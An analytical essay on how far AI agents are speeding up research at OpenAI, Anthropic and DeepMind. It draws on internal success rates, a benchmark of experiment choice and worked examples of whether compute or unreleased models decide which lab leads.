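OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code.

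Agents still need human help with longer jobs. The Rundown AI notes that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more compute, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

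*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts suggest that the best models can do tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability, while Naam's ratios imply only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Real work is messier than a test, but a company may also give its agents some tasks that nobody could finish, which would lower the internal figures.

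In October, DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its research. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon adds that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved, and Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu was much less cautious, saying that AI's help was a major factor in the Gemini 4 models.

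METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main benchmark measure. If Anthropic's effective compute used to grow fifteenfold a year and its hardware still grows fivefold, a doubled pace means its methods now improve about 45-fold a year (15<sup>2</sup> / 5). That is near the top of Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for the whole field, so either Anthropic's methods are improving unusually fast or the index overstates the company's pace.

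### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Choosing experiments is one of the hardest skills for a lab to write down. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100.

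Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The figure for OpenAI's o1 was 0.07. The frontier models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas it previously doubled every 14 months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore seem to have improved more at reaching good answers quickly than at finding much better ones. The problems also had clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

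None of the 540 final submissions by the models that were checked for new ideas had a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either, so the test can't show that people are better at inventing. It also didn't cover choosing which problems to work on, which may be where a research leader adds the most.

### If AI replaces scarce skill

The lead may return to whoever has the most compute. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so a lab whose researchers are mediocre at experiments can pay to use a model that is good at them. But running many agents and their experiments takes a lot of chips. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up agent bills of up to $23,000 a day.

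For example, suppose people at lab A find four new methods a year and people at lab B find eight. Each method makes its owner 1.2 times as efficient and stays secret for six months, so B has four unshared methods to A's two and is 1.4 times as efficient. Then both labs start using equally good AI researchers, which find methods in proportion to compute. A has twice as much compute, so its AI researchers add 24 methods a year while B's add 12. Methods are also rediscovered faster, so each now stays secret for only three months. A now has seven unshared methods to B's five and is 1.4 times as efficient as B, even though B's people still find twice as many methods as A's.

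In that case, an analyst should put more weight on chip counts and less on researcher departures. Losing a famous researcher would set a lab back less, and a stolen method would lose its value sooner. But the example depends on AI being able to find the same kinds of methods as people. If people remain better at inventing new ideas or choosing problems, the few who do either well could become more valuable, because agents would test their ideas faster.

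### If labs keep their best AI researchers to themselves

The other possibility is that using AI to do research makes secrets more valuable, because a lab's best researcher may be a model that nobody else can use. Epoch AI expects that leading labs could widen their lead this way even if the compute gap stayed the same. According to the *TasteVal* trend, a lab that uses a new model internally for three months before release gets twice as much from each hour of experimental compute as a rival limited to the model already on sale. This advantage is larger than OpenAI's estimated 1.5-fold lead over Anthropic in chips, but it applies only to experiments, and the biggest rivals also have unreleased models.

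A lab could add to its advantage by training a research model on its logs of which experiments failed and what its researchers decided next. A rival with as many chips would not have those logs. The small model Faraday learned to recreate published results, which suggests that some research skill can be learned from examples.

Some evidence suggests that unreleased models matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including internal models makes an acceleration much harder to deny and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace.

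Differences in speed quickly outweigh everything else in the calculation. If two labs start level, and the faster then moves at *s* times the old pace and the slower at *r* times, the faster lab's lead after a year is 12 × (*s*/*r* − 1) months. The lead is 12 months at speeds of 2 and 1, and four months at 2 and 1.5. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed were close to 1.3 or 3, so its lead after a year over a rival at 1.3 could be anything from zero to nearly 16 months.

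In the worked comparison, A is three weeks ahead today. If AI makes B twice as fast but A only 1.5 times as fast, B will be about three and a half months ahead in a year, regardless of which lab has more chips now. An analyst should therefore report the current lead and the forecast separately, and revise the forecast whenever new evidence emerges about either lab's speed.

The October scores don't yet show one lab pulling away from the others. Opus 5.5 tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart note that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February, although DeepMind had just reported no significant speed-up. But the scores cover only released models, and an advantage from AI research would appear first in labs' unreleased models.
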